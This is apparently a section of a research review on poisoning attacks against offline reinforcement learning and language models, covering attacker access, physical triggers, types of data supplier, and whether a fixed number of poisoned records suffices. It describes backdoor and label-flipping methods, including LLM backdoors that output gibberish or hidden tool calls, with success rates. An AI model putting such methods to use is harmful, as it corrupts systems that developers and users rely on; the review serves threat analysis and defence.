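Someone who supplies a small part of a dataset may never see the rest. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests this case by giving CSDPC's attacker access to only a random stretch of consecutive records. The victim was CQL on Walker2d, which had a return of 3132 without poisoning. The poisoning rate was 1%. The columns show different limits on how far the attacker may change each entry, as a share of the largest entry in the same state or action.

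| Data the attacker can access | Return with changes of up to 5% | Return with changes of up to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 438 (−86%) | 299 (−90%) |
| 20% | 604 (−81%) | 433 (−86%) |
| 10% | 665 (−79%) | 527 (−83%) |
| 5% | 725 (−77%) | 620 (−80%) |
| 1% | 952 (−70%) | 723 (−77%) |

With changes of up to 5%, the attack still removed 70% of the return when it had access to 1% of the data, compared with 86% when it had full access. The effect with limited access was therefore about 81% of the effect with full access. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 86%, but that figure fits only the larger changes.

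It is unclear how many records the attacker altered. The attacker had access to 1% of the dataset's million records, or 10,000. The attacker altered all 10,000 if the 1% poisoning rate refers to the whole dataset, but only 100 if it refers to the accessible records. The second reading seems more likely, because the paper also reports results for a 5% poisoning rate with 1% access, which under the first reading would require altering 50,000 records with access to only 10,000.

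On that reading, slight changes to 0.01% of the records destroyed most of the agent's performance. This would be far more efficient than any other attack on overall performance in the table, but the evidence comes from one task, one victim and one listed random seed. There is also no control with random changes of the same size to the same stretch of records. Until someone repeats the test, it is better evidence that the attacker can plan without seeing everything than that a hundred records are enough.

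Planning from a small sample could work on this dataset because the medium-level data all comes from one partly trained policy. CSDPC looks for rare sequences, and ten thousand consecutive steps contain at least ten episodes of the same robot walking in the same way, so sequences that are rare in the sample are probably rare in the rest of the data. A contributor to a dataset that combines many robots and tasks could not draw this conclusion from their own records.

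Limited access is less of a problem for a backdoor attack. The attacker needs false records that link a trigger to an action, and can make these without knowing what other contributors have recorded. Choosing the most influential records, as CS-GBA does, requires access to more of the dataset.

### Attackers who must show a trigger

A language model's trigger can be a phrase that any user types, but a trigger for a robot or a car has to reach its sensors. A roadside sign could reproduce BAFFLE's white patch in a camera image. In the robot tasks, BAFFLE's trigger consists of velocity readings, so the attacker would have to make the robot move at the right speeds or interfere with its sensors.

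CS-GBA's trigger is even harder to present. Zhao and colleagues set one sensor reading to its 95th percentile without changing the readings that normally rise and fall with it. Ordinary movement will rarely produce this mismatch, so someone has to falsify the sensor signal while the robot is running. An attacker with that access could mislead an unpoisoned agent directly, although a backdoor might make the effect larger or more reliable.

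On a real robot, an attacker may be able to change only some of the sensor readings. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tested backdoors on a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser distance sensor. A printed patch changes the camera image but not the laser readings, and earlier backdoor methods had limited success under this constraint. The paper's own method, designed for this constraint, worked more reliably at a poisoning rate of 5%, and the robot still reached its goal in 89.1% of trials without the patch. The robot's policy was trained with PPO, an online algorithm, so the result is evidence about the trigger, not about offline training.

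An ordinary event can also serve as the trigger, such as two cars passing at once in the driving study. The attacker then needs no access to the deployed agent but can't control when the failure happens. To cause a failure at a particular time and place, an attacker needs access to both the data and the deployed agent, and a supplier of training data may not have access to the agent. The CSDPC paper calls this access a stringent precondition.

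### How data reaches the learner

The threat models describe access in general terms. In practice, different people supply different fields of a dataset, so each of them would find some attack goals much easier to achieve than others.

| Supplier | What the supplier sees | Fields the supplier can change | Goals that fit best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of a public dataset | All the data | All | Any, especially a backdoor |
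| Contributor to pooled robot data | Their own records, and the rest if it is public | All fields in their own records | A backdoor, or bad behaviour in tasks that few others record |
| Contractor who labels rewards | The records they label | Rewards or preference labels | A target policy, degradation or a false evaluation |
| Insider | The data, the algorithm and often the evaluation | All | Any, including a precise target policy |
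| User whose behaviour becomes training data | Their own activity | Clicks, ratings and part of the state | Promoting or demoting one outcome |

#### Public hosts and contributors

The host of a public dataset most resembles the attacker in BAFFLE, who can see and change all the data but does not know who will download it or which algorithm they will use. Users who can test agents in a simulator, as they can with D4RL, would notice a large loss of return, so a backdoor suits the host better than an attack that lowers return in ordinary tests. The host also cannot choose the victim, so a company that wants to harm one competitor would have to poison the dataset for everyone and hope the competitor uses it.

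Gong and colleagues stress that almost anyone can contribute to open-source collections, and Zhao and colleagues write that offline datasets often combine crowdsourced or third-party data, which makes their integrity hard to ensure. Neither threat model includes a maintainer who inspects contributions. A review might catch crude attacks, such as thousands of records with identical sensor readings, so open access alone does not show that false data would be accepted.

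A contributor's share of the whole dataset can understate their influence. For example, a laboratory that supplies 1% of the episodes in a pooled robot dataset might supply half of those in which a robot opens a drawer, so the poisoning rate for that task could reach 50%. In Zhang and colleagues' lower bound, the attacker similarly concentrates false records where genuine ones are scarce. A maintainer who wants to limit any single contributor's influence would have to measure shares by task as well as overall.

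Some attacks leave the recorded actions unchanged. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), the attacker only adds a trigger to observations in which a driver accelerates. Marking 5% of those observations, or 2.31% of the dataset, gave the attacker nearly complete control over whether the trained agent accelerated. A reviewer who checked whether each action suited the driving situation would find no errors.

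#### Contractors and users

Developers often pay people to judge outcomes. Wu and colleagues describe how an attacker could corrupt these judgments by signing up on a crowdsourcing site such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific, working for an outsourcing firm, or bribing existing annotators. None of these methods requires breaking into anything, but accounts and bribes cost money, which limits how much data the attacker can poison.

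Wu and colleagues' attacker has a goal that fits this access. If $C$ is a set of outcomes to promote, $R_\theta$ the reward model that the victim learns, and $x$ a random alternative, the attacker flips labels to maximise

$$\sum_{c \in C} \Pr_x\big[R_\theta(c) \ge R_\theta(x)\big].$$

To demote the outcomes, the attacker minimises the same sum. A seller could use this to push a product up a recommendation list or a competitor's down. This goal is narrower than imposing a full target policy, because the attacker does not care what the system does with everything else. In a test on language-model safety, flipping 0.3% of the labels gave nearly 100% success. In many of the other tests, on control tasks and recommendations, 1% to 10% was enough.

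Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably identify false preference labels. A contractor who records measurable rewards has less freedom to falsify them. For example, if the reward is the distance a robot travelled, the owner can recalculate it from the recorded positions.

Developers of language models often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention this route in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, but add that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of tampering with web pages. They cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of a common training dataset.

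Users supply data without being asked. In a recommender system, they control their clicks and ratings but not which items the system shows or what other users do. A small amount of activity can still change an item's click rate substantially if it is concentrated on that item. Suppose an item has 100 clicks from 2,000 views, a rate of 5%. If fake accounts added 200 views and clicked every time, the rate would rise to 13.6%. Those 200 views would make up 0.002% of a log of ten million.

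A user's false data may also never reach training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers a platform that directs malicious users to corrupt a rival's data. Some of these users fail, and the rival does not select everything the others produce, so the paper caps the number of flipped labels at a fraction $\kappa$ of the comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons and $\kappa = 0.1$, for example, at most 100 flips take effect. If the attacker cannot predict which ones, careful planning helps less.

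#### Insiders

Only an insider, or perhaps the company that runs the training, is likely to know as much as Ma and colleagues' attacker. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the attacker is a training platform that finds the comparisons on a chosen topic in a customer's dataset and swaps the preferred and rejected answers. The reward model then learns the wrong preferences for that topic.

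Medical records fit this category better than the others, because the public cannot usually add to a hospital's treatment histories. Staff and software suppliers may be able to change them, and may also have access to the records that the hospital uses to judge a new policy. An insider with both kinds of access could realistically carry out the attack on off-policy evaluation. If researchers calculate rewards from recorded outcomes, altering an outcome also changes the reward.

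Insiders may also have easier options, such as replacing the trained model, although poisoning the data has the advantage of affecting every model the organisation later trains on it.

### A fixed number of false records or a fixed share

A growing dataset dilutes a small supplier's influence if an attack needs a certain share of the records. If the attack instead needs a certain number of records, growth doesn't help the data owner, and a larger dataset usually has more suppliers for an attacker to imitate.

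Souly and colleagues tested this on language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

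The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples during fine-tuning, the success of a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

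Later experiments support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they don't support one universal threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a language-model agent issue a hidden call to a software tool. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor reached a success rate of 90% with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Even 750 examples could be too few when they made up 49% of the data, but with about 1,000 or more the backdoor commonly worked. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), 200 poisoned examples, or 5% of the data, gave a success rate of 99.64% on larger agents. Triggers made of random text needed more examples than natural ones.

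#### Why the finding may not carry over

One possible explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned samples is that the trigger never occurs in clean data. For example, suppose a learner averages the rewards for each action. If an action has 100 genuine rewards of 0 and the attacker adds 100 false rewards of 1, the average becomes 0.5. With 10,000 genuine rewards, it becomes only about 0.01. But if every false record shows a lit lamp and no genuine record does, the action's average reward with the lamp on is 1 in both cases, because no genuine data dilutes it.

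The same reasoning suggests that the finding could apply to backdoors in offline reinforcement learning but not to attacks without a trigger. If an attacker wants to make the agent worse or teach it a target policy, the poisoned records have to outweigh genuine records of the same situations. Theoretical bounds on untargeted degradation depend on the poisoning rate, and Nika and colleagues' upper bounds on the number of invented comparisons grow in proportion to the size of the genuine dataset.

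Even for backdoors, the result may not transfer to offline reinforcement learning. Gibberish is a simple response that fits any context, whereas a BAFFLE agent has to respond to the trigger with an action that is bad in its current state. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data, and the higher threshold for hidden tool calls suggests that it might. They also note that larger language models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the effect of additional clean text. Networks in offline reinforcement learning are much smaller. The CQL agent in the CSDPC experiments evaluates actions with a network of three 256-unit layers, which has well under a million parameters. Offline algorithms usually train on the same records many times, which might help the attacker, but because of pessimism the attacker might need more false records to make the bad action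 look well supported.

The numbers are also hard to compare, because the result depends on which units are matched. BAFFLE's 100,000 false records in HalfCheetah would fill 100 episodes. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. BAFFLE used fewer false items if an episode is matched to a document or a record to a token, but 400 times as many if a record is matched to a document.

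To test whether clean data dilutes an attack, researchers would need to keep the number of false records fixed while they enlarge the clean dataset. When Gong and colleagues tested higher poisoning rates, they changed both the number and the share of false records. They kept the number fixed when they compared replacing clean records with adding false ones, but the share was 10% with replacement and about 9% with addition, a difference too small to reveal dilution.

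### Real incidents

The threat models in the table rest on plausible scenarios, such as a dishonest data supplier or an altered public file, not on recorded attacks. There is also no general rate of poisoning from which to estimate the risk. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, reports that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked gives a figure for how often such attacks happen. The practical danger of poisoned data in offline reinforcement learning is therefore unmeasured, which is a reason to doubt Zhao and colleagues' description of it as "a practical and imminent threat", although the threat may still be real.

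Even a complete absence of reported cases would prove little. Suppose organisations train agents on $m$ datasets from outside sources, an attacker poisons each with probability $p$, and the victim discovers and reports an attack with probability $q$. If these events are independent, the probability of no reports at all is

$$(1-pq)^m.$$

If each of 100 datasets has a probability $p = 5\%$ of being poisoned, and victims report each attack with probability $q = 10\%$, five datasets would be poisoned on average, but the probability of no reports would be about 61%. If victims reported 90% of attacks, that probability would fall to 1%, and a lack of reports would be strong evidence that attacks are rarer than assumed.

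How often attacks are reported probably depends on the attacker's goal. A developer whose agent loses most of its return knows something is wrong, but may blame a software error or poor data instead of an attacker. Attacks with other goals can leave test results looking normal, so the developer may have no reason to look for a problem. A lack of reports would therefore be better evidence against crude sabotage than against attacks with other goals.
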